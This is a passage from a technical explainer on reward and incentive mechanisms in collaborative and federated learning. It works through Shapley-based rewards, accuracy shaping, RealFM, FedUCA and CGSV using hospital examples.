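The test also assumes that the hospitals that leave will be generous to each other. If B and C split off and used the proportional rule, B would get 24 points and C would get 8, fewer than the 12 it gets by staying. To get C to leave, B would have to promise it better terms than those B had just rejected for itself. A group whose members are unlikely to make or trust such promises could reasonably set *ρ* above the stability limit.

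At *ρ* = 0, everyone gets the best model, including a participant that contributed nothing. This maximises group welfare but is unfair. Very small positive values have nearly the same effect. At *ρ* = 0.1, a participant with 1% of the top score gets 63% of the best model's value, while one with a score of exactly zero gets nothing. A small error in a score near zero could therefore change the reward greatly.

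Errors in the top score also matter, because every other reward depends on *φ**. If the server overestimates A's score by 10%, A still gets the best model, but B's level falls from 21 to 19.1 and C's from 12 to 10.9 when *ρ* = 1. When *ρ* = 0.5, the same error lowers B's and C's levels by less than 5%.

The formula can also fail when a participant's Shapley value is negative, because a negative number raised to a fractional power is generally undefined. This may happen if the participant's data makes most coalitions worse. In their later work on privacy, Sim and colleagues suggested that the server could give more weight to marginal contributions that are not negative, such as what a participant adds to the empty coalition. The participant's score would then be a different weighted average and no longer the Shapley value.

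### What the experiments found

Sim and colleagues tested the rule in 2020 with information gain as the value function. In one test, three participants each had 250 artificial examples. Participant 1's examples covered the whole range of one input, while participant 2's and participant 3's each covered half. The Shapley values of participants 1, 2 and 3 were 34.6, 29.2 and 30.8.

Individual rationality held even with proportional rewards, but the group was unstable because participants 2 and 3 had complementary data and could do better as a pair. Lowering *ρ* to the stability limit raised participant 3's reward to the value of the model it could train with participant 2. The reward models' predictions improved as *ρ* fell.

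On the diabetes and house-price data, at *ρ* = 0.5 rather than *ρ* = 1, more rewards satisfied individual rationality and low scorers' predictions were closer to the best model's.

Another problem is that reward levels that differ in information gain may hardly differ in accuracy. In a test with ten participants at *ρ* = 0.5, most participants' predictions were nearly as good as the best model's, probably because a fraction of the data, or a noisier version of it, was enough to predict well. Sim and colleagues suggest a larger *ρ* in such cases, if the group wants participants to notice the difference.

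In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) returned to proportional rewards but changed the value function. They used measures under which two coalitions with no members in common are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Shapley values then satisfy individual rationality without an exponent. Accuracy does not meet this condition on coalitions, but a group can value each coalition by how much accuracy the full group would lose without it. The three hospitals' individual values are then 9, 3 and 6, and their Shapley values stay at 16.5, 10.5 and 6.

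Each score is now at least as high as the value it has to match. However, A's score is now compared with the 9 points the group would lose without A, instead of the 24 points A can reach alone. A hospital deciding whether to join would still want to know whether the model it would receive is more accurate than the one it could train alone.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, whose main tests had three participants, every reward was worth more than the recipient's own data by the chosen measure. On handwritten digits, lower rewards generally meant worse predictions, but not at every step. They attribute the exceptions to approximation errors and randomness in training.

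### Rewarding early arrival

Chen and colleagues changed the value function to make rewards depend on when participants join. Early participants take a bigger risk and may encourage others to follow. One of their methods divides the project into periods and calculates Shapley values among the participants present in each. Anyone absent gets the value of their own data for that period. The final score is a weighted average over the periods, and the coordinator chooses the weights.

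Suppose hospital B misses the first of two equally weighted periods. With the values 9, 3 and 6, B's average score falls from 10.5 to 6.75. A's falls from 16.5 to 12.75, even though A was on time, because under this measure A and B earn credit for their overlapping data only once both are present. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment with artificial data, where one participant's delay reduced all three rewards.

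This seems hard to defend when the server can copy the finished model for free. Withholding accuracy from A after B has joined does not make B arrive any sooner, and A could not have prevented the delay. Chen and colleagues also list legal approval as a reason for late arrival, and a hospital may have little control over how long that takes. A group could penalize a participant only for delays that it chose.

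### The ratio-based Shapley value

The ratio-based Shapley value, which Filter and colleagues proposed in October 2025, keeps the rule with *ρ* and changes the scores that go into it. The ordinary Shapley value counts how many points a participant adds to a coalition. The ratio-based version counts the proportion by which the participant improves it:

*v(S ∪ {i})* / *v(S)* − 1

The score is the average of this figure over all joining orders. If the coalition *S* has no value, as when *i* joins first, the figure is zero.

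Filter and colleagues argue that raising a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% may matter more than raising a strong one's from 90% to 92%. Both the ordinary measure and the ratio-based measure give more credit for the first gain, so this example doesn't show how they differ. A rise from 10% to 15% and one from 80% to 90% would show the difference. The ordinary measure gives more credit for the second because it is ten points rather than five, while the ratio-based measure gives more for the first because it is a 50% improvement rather than 12.5%.

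The hospitals' ratio-based scores are 0.875, 0.554 and 0.171. At *ρ* = 1 their levels are 33, 20.9 and 6.5, so C loses almost half of the 12 points it gets from ordinary Shapley values and barely beats its standalone model. C scores low because it is weak alone. When A joins C, the gain rises from 6 points to 30, which gives A a figure of 4, and B gets 3 for joining C. C gets nothing for its own 6 points, and its largest contribution to another coalition is raising B's gain by a third.

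Filter and colleagues expected their method to help participants with low scores, and it did in their simulation of seven participants. The simulation involved no model training, and they set each coalition's value with a square-root formula. The hospital example shows that participants with low scores do not always benefit, even when, like C, they have the kind of distinctive data that the method is supposed to favour.

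The new scores still satisfy feasibility, weak efficiency and slightly weaker versions of the fairness conditions. The limits on *ρ* for individual rationality and stability have the same form as before, with the new scores replacing the ordinary ones. For the hospitals, the stability limit falls only slightly, from 0.705 to 0.697. In Sim and colleagues' two-participant example, however, *ρ* must fall to about 0.33 for participant 2 to do as well as it would alone, compared with 0.92 under the ordinary scores.

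Sometimes no positive *ρ* is low enough. Suppose every other hospital already holds all of a small clinic's data. The clinic adds nothing to any of them, and the ratio-based method ignores what it can do alone, so its score is zero and it receives a worthless model. Its ordinary Shapley value would be positive because it joins first in some orders. The ratio-based method is therefore risky for a group whose members may hold duplicate data.

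### Equal gains for every pair

Sim and colleagues' conditions allow more than one way of setting rewards, as the ratio-based rule shows. In *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) add the condition that any two participants must gain equally from each other's presence. Only one set of rewards meets this condition while giving someone the best model in every coalition, so there is no *ρ* to choose.

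The server works upwards from small coalitions:

1. A participant on its own gets its standalone value. The hospitals start at 24, 18 and 6.
2. In each pair, both members gain the same amount, and the larger of the two levels equals the pair's value. A and B get 27 and 21, A and C get 30 and 12, and B and C get 24 and 12.
3. In the full group, A gets 33, which is 3 more than it would have without B. B must therefore get 3 more than it would have without A, which makes 27. A also gets 6 more than it would have without C, so C gets 6 more than the 12 it would have without A, or 18.

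The resulting levels of 33, 27 and 18 are stable, and B and C both get more than they would at *ρ* = 0.7. Participant 2 in the earlier example gets 6, more than the 5 it has alone. The method guarantees individual rationality as long as extra data never lowers a coalition's value, but it does not guarantee stability in general.

It can also reduce an existing member's reward when someone new joins. In one of Filter and colleagues' examples with four participants, participant 2's reward falls from 7 to 5 when participant 1 joins the other three, because the newcomer makes participant 2 easier to replace. Existing members could then have a reason to keep out a newcomer with useful data, which is a problem for a group that wants to grow. The server also has to calculate rewards for every coalition, so the work doubles with each new participant.

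### Who should choose ρ, and when

If contributions are fixed, lowering *ρ* never gives anyone a worse model. A keeps its 33 points at every setting, while B and C gain as *ρ* falls. Participants that cared only about their own model would therefore have no reason to choose a positive *ρ*. Only the earlier arguments for unequal rewards, about incentives and fairness to large contributors, can justify one.

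Once participants know their scores, they also have self-interested reasons to prefer a particular *ρ*. If A competes with B for patients, A will want a high *ρ* to keep B's model weak, and it loses nothing by asking for one. B and C will want *ρ* to be zero and can outvote A. Each can present its preference as a view about fairness, so debating fairness is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

This is a reason to decide before anyone knows the scores. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants may agree on a smaller *ρ* if they do not yet know how their contributions compare. A hospital that does not know whether it will be A, B or C has to consider how each would fare. But hospitals usually have some idea of how much data they hold, so the largest may guess correctly that it will score highest.

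Another drawback of agreeing on *ρ* in advance is that its limits depend on coalition values that nobody knows until training has begun. A *ρ* of 0.8 might seem reasonable beforehand but would leave the three hospitals unstable. The group can instead agree on a procedure, such as using the highest *ρ* up to 1 that satisfies stability. This keeps rewards as close to proportional as the participants' outside options allow.

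The procedure needs a margin for error. If B and C could really reach 25 points together but the server measured 24, the true limit would be 0.614, and a *ρ* of 0.7 would give B a reason to leave. A *ρ* of 0.6 would avoid this by giving B 25.2 points. Participants can also distort the limit through the data they submit, because the earlier scheme values data without checking that it is truthful, as Sim and colleagues (2026) point out.

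Someone outside the group could make the choice. In the privacy scheme of Sim and colleagues, the coordinator sets *ρ* within the limit for individual rationality, and their experiments used 0.2. That value would give the three hospitals levels of 33, 30.1 and 27.0. A public health agency might want a value this low because it cares about patients at every hospital. A coordinator that depends on hospital A for funding might not, so the members should know who pays the coordinator before letting it decide.

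Secure aggregation can prevent anyone from calculating the stability limit. The calculation requires the values of coalitions of every size, but in a group of ten nobody can test those with two to eight members. The participants can still check individual rationality. For stability, they would have to either reveal more about their updates or choose a low *ρ* without being sure it is low enough.

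## Setting rewards so that participants supply more data

The reward rules in the previous section apply to participants that have already decided what to contribute, and they don't necessarily give anyone a reason to collect more data. Under the rule with *ρ*, for instance, the top scorer already gets the best model, so collecting more data benefits it only by improving that model.

Rewarding participants for supplying more data matters more when they have to produce that data. A hospital's old scans exist whether or not it joins, so the group may only need to make sharing them worthwhile. Labelling new scans costs money, so to get more of them, a scheme has to offer a reward for each extra batch that is worth at least as much to the hospital as the labelling costs.

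### How much a participant collects alone

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, model this decision. A participant that works alone and collects *m* data points has a utility of

*u(m)* = *a(m)* − *c* · *m*

where *a(m)* is the accuracy of its model and *c* is the cost of one data point, measured in accuracy. A cost of 0.001 means that a point is worth collecting only if it raises accuracy by at least 0.1 percentage points. For accuracy they use a formula with diminishing returns:

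*a(m)* = *a_opt* − 2√(*k* / *m*)

If the formula gives a negative number, accuracy is set to zero. *a_opt* is the highest accuracy achievable with unlimited data, and *k* measures the task's difficulty.

Suppose *a_opt* is 0.95, *k* is 1 and *c* is 0.001. Single data points are unrealistically useful with these numbers, so a point could stand for a batch of labelled scans. The next point adds about √*k* / *m*^(3/2) to accuracy, and the participant stops collecting when this falls to *c*:

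*m** = *k*^(1/3) / *c*^(2/3)

Here *m** is 100 points. They give an accuracy of 0.75 and cost 0.10, so the participant's utility is 0.65.

### Why equal sharing stops most collection

Now suppose ten such participants pool their data and all receive the same model. Once the pool holds 100 points, nobody collects another point, because it would raise accuracy by less than 0.001. Accuracy stays at 0.75, which each participant could have reached alone. Any split of the 100 points, whether ten each or all from one participant, is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing its own contribution.

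Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when participants' costs differ, only the one with the lowest cost collects any data. For example, a participant with a cost of 0.002 per data point would collect 63 points alone. But if another participant has a cost of 0.001 and collects 100, the next point is worth only 0.001 to anyone, so the first participant collects nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues apply this to a law that makes self-driving car companies share their road data. Each company would cut back its own driving, and all would end up with about as much data as before.

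Equal sharing doesn't improve the model, but it raises participants' average utility from 0.65 to 0.74 because they collect 100 points between them instead of 100 each.

### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues' solution, accuracy shaping, ties the model that a participant receives to the amount of data it supplies:

1. Up to *m**, the participant receives a model only as good as the one it could train on its own data.
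2. Beyond *m**, the accuracy of its model rises in a straight line, by slightly more than *c* for each extra point.
3. At an amount called *m_max*, the line reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data, and the participant receives that model.

Giving nothing extra in the first stage is safe because the participant would collect that much anyway. In the second stage, each point earns slightly more than it costs, so the participant keeps going until it reaches the third. If the small bonus above cost is close to zero, *m_max* is the solution to

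*a(m_max + others' data)* = *a(m**) + *c* · (*m_max* − *m**)

For ten identical participants this becomes

0.95 − 2 / √(10*m*) = 0.75 + 0.001 · (*m* − 100)

which gives about 261 points each. The pool of roughly 2,610 points has an accuracy of 0.91. Each participant pays 0.26 for its data, so its utility is 0.65, exactly what it had alone.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no scheme can collect more data than this while guaranteeing every participant a model at least as good as its standalone one. Larger groups can collect somewhat more from each participant, but never more than three times *m**, because accuracy cannot rise above *a_opt*. In the example, that limit is 300 points per participant, and even in a group of two each would supply 200.

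### Who benefits from the extra data

The table compares accuracy shaping with the alternatives for the ten participants. The third row shows the amount that would maximize their average utility.

| Arrangement | Points from each | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Working alone | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Equal sharing | 10 on average | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Best for the participants | 46 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
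| Accuracy shaping | 261 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Participants do worse by their own measure under accuracy shaping than under equal sharing, because all the gains from working together go into collecting more data. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this because the benefit reaches the people who use the model, such as the passengers of a safer car. This is a good argument if participants undervalue accuracy, as a hospital might if it counts its own savings but not its patients' health. But if their utility already includes those benefits, the group is collecting too much data. Going from 46 data points each to 261 raises accuracy by 0.05 and costs each participant 0.21.

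A group can choose a rule between these extremes. It could give the full model to anyone who supplies at least 46 points and a model of standalone quality to everyone else. If the others comply, a participant gets 0.81 by supplying 46 points and at most 0.65 by supplying fewer, so it has a strong reason to comply too. Any requirement between 10 and 261 points would also work. The designer can therefore choose how to split the gain between a better model and lower costs for participants.

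Leaving participants some of the gain also makes the scheme more robust. If accuracy rises by 0.00101 for each extra point, a participant that collects 161 extra points ends up only 0.0016 better off. That is less than the random error of a test on 1,000 scans, which is typically about 0.009, so nobody could tell whether the server had delivered the promised reward. If accuracy rises by 0.0012 per point instead, each participant supplies 232 points, accuracy is still 0.91 and utility rises to 0.68.

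### Tasks too expensive for one participant

Some tasks are too costly for anyone to attempt alone. The accuracy formula is positive only when *m* is greater than 4*k* / *a_opt*², or 4.4 points in the example. At the best amount, *m**, the participant's utility is *a_opt* − 3(*kc*)^(1/3). This is positive only if

*c* < *a_opt*³ / (27*k*)

which is about 0.032 here. Karimireddy and colleagues print different formulas for these two thresholds, 4*a_opt*² / *k* and *a_opt*³ / (3*k*), which appear to be slips. The second would make the task worthwhile at any cost up to 0.286. But at a cost of 0.1, *m** is about 4.6 points, which would cost 0.46 and give an accuracy of only 0.02.

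Equal sharing does not help with such tasks, because each participant still bears the full cost of any point it collects. Accuracy shaping can help. At a cost of 0.04 per point, ten participants would supply about 20 points each and reach an accuracy of 0.81, but their utility would be zero, no better than if they had not tried.

Participants might also never start supplying data. If nobody else supplies any, the server has nothing extra to offer, so supplying nothing is another equilibrium. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could prevent this by committing to collect some data itself.

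### When participants can lie about their costs

The server needs to know *c* to set the reward line, and participants have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose nine participants supply 261 points each and the tenth claims a cost of 0.002 when its real cost is 0.001. The tenth participant's reward line then starts at 63 points instead of 100 and rises twice as fast. It gets the full model by supplying 169 points, and its utility rises from 0.65 to 0.74.

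Karimireddy and colleagues discourage this as *Paid with Models* does, by offering a weaker model with the high-cost terms. They assume that each participant has one of two possible costs and that the server has only the probability of each. Suppose the costs are 0.001 and 0.002, equally likely, and the group of ten has five participants of each kind. By their formulas, each low-cost participant supplies about 251 data points and receives the full model, with an accuracy of 0.90. Each high-cost participant supplies 78 points and receives a model with an accuracy of 0.73.

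High-cost participants are no worse off than they would be alone. But if a hospital's costs really are high, it would be hard to justify to its patients a model that was weakened only to stop others from lying about their costs.

Payments can also discourage lying. In *FACT or Fiction*, Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) have each participant pay a penalty if it uses a different amount of data from what its reported cost implies it would use alone. Participants also pay a fee, and the server returns money to them through a competition in which reporting the true cost is the best strategy. If each participant in the example went back to the amount it would use alone, each would use 100 data points and the accuracy would be 0.89. The scheme assumes that everyone's data comes from the same source and that participants neither collude nor know one another's costs.

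A simpler method, from *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Kong, Li and Zhou, 2022), does not use participants' costs or require them to report how much data they used. The server tests each participant's uploaded model, ranks the results, and combines each model only with those ranked below it. The top participant therefore benefits from everyone's data, while the bottom one benefits only from its own.

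Kong and colleagues prove that participants supply at least as much data as they would under equal sharing, provided the server has a representative test set and measures performance accurately. They assume that a participant's access to others' data rises smoothly with its own data. Under a ranking, however, extra scans don't improve a hospital's reward until they move it past a rival, and then the reward may improve a lot. Among similar participants, random error in the test could decide who gets the best model.

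### Uneven data and RealFM

Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that every data point is equally useful to everyone, and that participants send their data to the server. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its scheme, RealFM, keeps the three stages of accuracy shaping but gives each participant its own accuracy formula and collects only model updates. RealFM can also pay participants, though the experiments did not include payments.

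RealFM also lets the value of accuracy vary. The main experiments use the payoff

*φ(a)* = 1 / (1 − *a*)² − 1

so that a gain is worth more when accuracy is already high. A rise from 48% to 49% adds 0.15 to this payoff, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 7,500. Bornstein and colleagues argue that the most accurate product in a competitive market attracts the most customers.

The researchers tested RealFM with 8 and 16 participants on CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits. They trained standalone and shared models, measured the difference in accuracy, and used the reward formula to calculate how much extra data a participant would supply to get the better model. They report that in some tests this calculated amount, which nobody actually collected, was about 10,000 times as much as under a version in which value rises in proportion to accuracy. On MNIST, the shared model was only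 a couple of percentage points more accurate than the standalone models, so the reward formula accounts for most of the effect. The experiments estimate how much data participants would supply if they valued accuracy as the formula assumes, but provide no evidence that they do.

RealFM's guarantee also requires the shared model to be more accurate than every participant's standalone model. Bornstein and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail when one participant's data is very different from the rest. The scheme allows participants to have different data, but it rewards them for how much they supply and not for how useful it is to others. A clinic with the group's only scans of a rare tumour would get no extra credit for them. Participants must also tell the server their true costs and how much they value accuracy.

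### Would the server really withhold the model?

When costs are known, accuracy shaping gives everyone the full model in the end. Participants supply 261 data points only because they believe the server would otherwise send them a worse model. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a credible threat and assume the server always follows its published rule.

The rule may be hard to follow. Suppose one hospital supplies 50 points and the others supply 261 each. The server has a model with an accuracy of 0.91 but must send that hospital one with an accuracy of 0.67. Because the hospitals have already supplied their data, withholding the better model produces no more of it and leaves that hospital's patients with worse diagnoses. A public health agency might well send the better model anyway. If the hospitals expect this, they have the same incentives as under equal sharing and will collect very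 little data.

The group could commit to the rule by putting it in a contract. But if it can enforce a contract, it could also require a set amount of data from each member, much as existing networks ask for roughly equal contributions. Accuracy shaping is more useful when the group cannot agree on amounts, or when members want the option of supplying less and accepting a weaker model.

Participants see the shared model during training, so RealFM relies on them to keep only the final model the server sends them. Where participants might not do this, Bornstein and colleagues suggest training models of different sizes, with larger ones for participants that contribute more.

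### When participants need different things

Participants may also want different levels of accuracy, or accuracy on different cases. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Blum and colleagues in which each participant supplies as little data as it can while reaching its own minimum payoff. Maleki and colleagues note that such a group may have no equilibrium.

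In an invented example, three hospitals can each share their whole archive or nothing. Hospital A needs either its own archive or B's in the training data, B needs its own or C's, and C needs its own or A's. If A shares, C doesn't need to. B then has to share, so A can stop. Once A stops, C must share, B can stop, and A has to start again, so the hospitals never settle. If they could share part of their archives, and two halves were as good as a whole, each could share half and none would have a reason to change.

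Maleki and colleagues avoid the problem by having each participant weigh payoff against cost, with no fixed minimum. They also let it adjust its contribution during training. In every round, each participant sends an update and the amount of data it will use next:

*new amount* = *old amount* + *step size* · (*marginal payoff* − *marginal cost*)

The amount of data each participant contributes must stay between that participant's minimum and maximum. Training otherwise follows federated averaging, so everyone receives the same model. Maleki and colleagues prove that the amounts settle at an equilibrium under certain conditions on payoffs and costs.

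In one experiment on MNIST, five participants could supply up to 60,000 images between them. Three increased their contributions to the maximum within about 1,000 rounds and two reduced theirs to zero, for a total of 46,000 images. In another experiment, where one participant's gain counted as a loss for the others, only two of the five continued to supply data.

The first experiment provides little evidence about free-riding, because its payoffs had no diminishing returns. Each participant's payoff depended on how closely the mix of classes in the data matched its own. Under that formula, an image adds 1 to its owner's payoff if all of the owner's images show the same digit, and 0.1 if they are split equally among the ten digits. If supplying each image reduced its owner's payoff by 0.5, the first owner would supply every image and the second none, whatever anyone else did. The group may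 then lose the participant with the most widely useful data, since the second owner's images cover every digit.

Maleki and colleagues also use a measure of social welfare to choose among multiple equilibria. They present it as favouring larger total contributions, but they define it as a loss to minimise. Because this loss rises with the total amount of data, minimising it should favour smaller contributions. The 46,000 images are therefore not evidence that this step increases supply.

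Their method finds the amounts participants are willing to supply but does not give them a new reason to supply more. They note that a 2025 method by Doshi and colleagues can reach the equilibrium with the greatest total welfare, but it uses payments.

### Keeping participants in the group

Participants also have to stay in the group. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the participant with the most data gains nothing from the others and leaves. The participant with the next most data could have gained only from the first, so it leaves too, and the group breaks up one member at a time.

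Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, try to prevent such departures by changing how much weight each participant's update gets. In their setting, a participant accepts the shared model only if it beats the participant's current local model on its own validation data. Otherwise it sits out the next round. Their method, FedUCA, works as follows:

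1. The server sends each participant the shared model and the weight that its last update received.
2. The participant mixes its own model with the rest of the group's in different proportions and tests each mixture. It fits a curve to the results and reports the curve to the server as three numbers, along with the lowest performance it will accept.
3. The server looks for weights that meet as many of these minimums as possible and keep any shortfalls small.
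4. If a participant sits out, the server continues to use its most recent update.

In the third step, the server chooses five sets of weights rather than one, and requires each participant's average performance across the five to meet that participant's minimum. It then uses the average of the five sets. Performance usually peaks at some middle weight, so the averaged set tends to perform better than the five sets do on average, which gives the server a margin of safety in meeting the minimums.

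The table shows the shared model's accuracy on the more uneven of two data splits. In the second row, everyone had to take part in the first five rounds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Federated averaging | 16.6% | 53.3% | 4.1% |
| Federated averaging, five compulsory rounds | 47.7% | 77.6% | 33.5% |
| FedUCA | 66.9% | 83.2% | 42.5% |

Between 51% and 54% of participants took part under FedUCA, compared with less than 12% under ordinary federated averaging. The first row overstates FedUCA's advantage. Under ordinary averaging, the first shared model was often worse than participants' own models, so most of them rejected it and later versions had few updates to learn from. Requiring participants to take part for five rounds removed much of this problem and reduced FedUCA's lead to 1.2 percentage points on the less uneven split of CIFAR-100.

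On CIFAR-10, using five sets of weights instead of one raised participation from 29% to 53%, but accuracy only from 63.8% to 66.9%. Most of FedUCA's advantage on that dataset therefore came from adjusting the weights at all, rather than from using several sets. On CIFAR-100, using five sets raised participation from 37% to 54% and accuracy from 36.8% to 42.5%.

FedUCA addresses whether participants stay, not how much data they collect. It leaves out the costs of taking part and assumes that participants report their curves and minimums honestly. A hospital that overstates its minimum could lead the server to choose weights that favor it over honest participants.

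## Giving participants models of different quality

At *ρ* = 0.7, hospital B should receive a model with a gain of 24.0 points over an untrained one, and hospital C should receive one with a gain of 16.3. The best model the three hospitals can train has a gain of 33, so the server must deliberately produce two weaker models. It can lower the quality of the data used to train a participant's model, or withhold part of what it sends the participant, either in every round of training or at the end.

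A weakened model should be close to the target, and its recipient should not be able to easily restore what the server left out. The weakening should also not make the best model worse, since hospital A has earned it.

### Adding noise to the other participants' data

The most precise control comes from the 2020 scheme of Sim and colleagues. Their server holds everyone's data, so it could train C's model on a subset of the records. But the number of possible subsets doubles with every extra record, and perhaps none of them gives exactly the right value. The server therefore uses noise, which it can adjust as finely as it likes:

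1. The server copies the pooled data. It keeps the recipient's own records unchanged and adds random noise to the outcomes in everyone else's. In a diabetes model, the outcome would be how far the disease has progressed.
2. It trains a model on this copy and calculates the information gain.
3. If the gain is above the target, the server increases the noise, and if it is below, the server reduces it. A root-finding algorithm repeats this until the two match.

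The recipient gets the best model when no noise is added. Adding noise can lower the model's quality to any level above what the recipient's own data would have given it, and unlimited noise lowers it to that minimum.

For example, suppose a participant has ten measurements of an unknown quantity and the others have 90 between them, with the same variances of 1 as in the earlier examples. The participant's own data gives an information gain of 1.20, and all 100 measurements give 2.31. To reach a target of 1.75, the server adds noise with a variance of about 3.1 to each of the other 90 measurements, which together then provide as much information as 22 measurements without added noise.

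A model can precisely meet its target for information gain and still predict less accurately than the recipient's standalone model, as some did in the tests on diabetes records and house prices. The random draw of noise also affects how well a model predicts, so Sim and colleagues tested five draws for each model.

The bigger obstacle is the amount of computation, because the server trains a separate model for each participant at every noise setting it tries. That is feasible for the small Bayesian models in the experiments, but a large neural network would need a full training run each time.

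### Sending back part of the combined update

In federated learning, the server sends something to participants in every round, so it can weaken what it sends each time. *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agreement score for this purpose, the cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV). The value of a coalition is the cosine similarity between its combined update and the full group's, and a participant's exact score is its Shapley value under that rule. To avoid testing every coalition, the server approximates the score by comparing each participant's update directly with the group's, and the paper proves a limit on the resulting error.

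Each round works as follows:

1. Every participant uploads its update. The server scales all the updates to the same length, giving *u_i* for participant *i*, so nobody gains influence by sending a large one.
2. The server adds up the scaled updates, using the participants' scores from the previous round as weights: *u_N* = Σ_i *r_i* · *u_i*.
3. It calculates each participant's agreement with the result, *ψ_i* = cos(*u_i*, *u_N*).
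4. It updates each score with a moving average, *r_i* ← *α* · *r_i* + (1 − *α*) · *ψ_i*, and divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1. The experiments used *α* = 0.95, so one bad round changes a score very little.
5. It decides how many of the combined update's *D* entries participant *i* will receive:

*q_i* = *D* · tanh(*β r_i*) / max_j tanh(*β r_j*)

6. It rounds *q_i* down, keeps that many of the largest entries, sets the others to zero and sends the result. The participant adds this to its own copy of the model.

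The function tanh rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at 1. The participant with the highest score always receives the whole update.

Xu and colleagues demonstrate the rule on MNIST handwritten digits with *β* = 1. Five participants had 600 images each, and three of the participants had some wrong labels.

| Participant | Wrong labels | Average score | Share of update withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
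| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| 4 | None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 5 | None | 0.342 | 1.1% |

Participants with more wrong labels ended up with models further from the server's and with higher training loss. Participant 3 was affected less than one would expect from the 83% figure, because the server withholds the smallest entries.

The setting *β* controls how generous the scheme is to low scorers, and an infinite *β* would give everyone the full update. Xu and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 2, but in that range the formula barely changes. With the average scores above, participant 3 would receive 13% of the entries at *β* = 1, 14% at *β* = 2 and 41% at *β* = 10. To guarantee a share *c* of the entries to anyone with a score of at least *r*, the server needs

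*β* ≥ ln[(1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*)] / (2*r*)

so participant 3 would be sure of half the update only at a *β* of about 12.8. Scores shrink as the group grows, since they add up to 1, and a larger group therefore needs a larger *β* for the same effect. Xu and colleagues do report that raising *β* from 1 to 2 lowered everyone's training loss in a test with ten participants, most of all for the weakest one.

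The next table gives the average accuracy of ten participants' final models at *β* = 1, with the best participant's accuracy in brackets. In the "uneven classes" rows, some participants had images of only one class and others had up to ten.

| Data | Standalone | Federated averaging | CGSV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, even | 91% (91%) | 93% (94%) | 96% (97%) |
| MNIST, uneven classes | 53% (92%) | 53% (93%) | 74% (95%) |
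| CIFAR-10, even | 46% (47%) | 48% (48%) | 61% (62%) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 31% (44%) | 32% (47%) | 35% (54%) |

Federated averaging normally gives every participant the same accuracy. Here, participants trained their copies of the model for one more pass through their own data, which probably explains the low averages in the uneven rows.

Scoring was also fast, taking 4.9 seconds with ten participants on MNIST, about 5% of the training time. A scheme that sampled Shapley values from validation accuracy took 11,938 seconds, or 141 times the training time. On CIFAR-10, the two methods took 55 and 58,836 seconds.

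The server controls how many entries it sends, but that number is only loosely related to the accuracy of the recipient's model. Xu and colleagues prove that a participant with a higher score ends a round with a lower training loss, but only if training has nearly settled and the participant's model was already closer to the server's by a set margin. They don't prove how large the difference will be. The agreement score also disadvantages participants with rare data, so the clinic with the unusual tumour could end up with one of the weakest models.

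Giving some participants weaker models in every round may also widen the gaps between participants over time. A participant with a weak model probably sends less useful updates, which lower its score and weaken its model further. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, observed a "rich get richer" effect in existing fair schemes and warn that it discourages participants with few resources. They propose estimating contributions first, then using those estimates to set rewards that gradually become equal.

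### Sending only some participants' updates

Wu and colleagues also reward participants during training, but they leave out whole updates instead of individual entries. Any contribution score will do. If participant *i* has contributed *p_i* and the group has set a ceiling of *p_ceil*, its reward rate is

*γ_i* = min{ (*p_i* / *p_ceil*)^(1 − *κ*), 1 }

where *κ*, between 0 and 1, makes rewards more equal as it rises. In each round, the server picks that fraction of the other participants at random, averages their updates with participant *i*'s own, and sends the average to *i*.

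In a group of 50, a hospital that contributes a quarter of the ceiling would receive 13 of the other 49 updates at *κ* = 0, and 25 at *κ* = 0.5. Because these updates are drawn at random from the same pool, the hospital gets a noisier version of the group's average. Its own update also has a weight of 1/14 at *κ* = 0 instead of 1/50, which tilts its model towards its own patients.

These small differences build up. After the first round, each participant calculates its next update from a slightly different model. The server then combines these updates, and each participant applies the result to its own model. Even the top contributor is affected, because its average includes updates that others calculated from poor models. Wu and colleagues call this error propagation. Their upper bound on how far a model can be from the best one doesn't shrink to zero with more training unless every participant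 contributes the maximum.

The remedy is a reference model that the server trains separately, preferably with everyone's updates. In each round, each participant has a small chance *q* of receiving the reference model instead of its usual reward, which wipes out its accumulated errors. In the proof, the weight of an error from *t* rounds ago is proportional to (1 − *q*)^*t*. The training steps also shrink over time, so new errors become smaller. Together, these effects make every participant's model converge to the best one, as long as contributions don't fall too quickly. The proof assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for neural networks.

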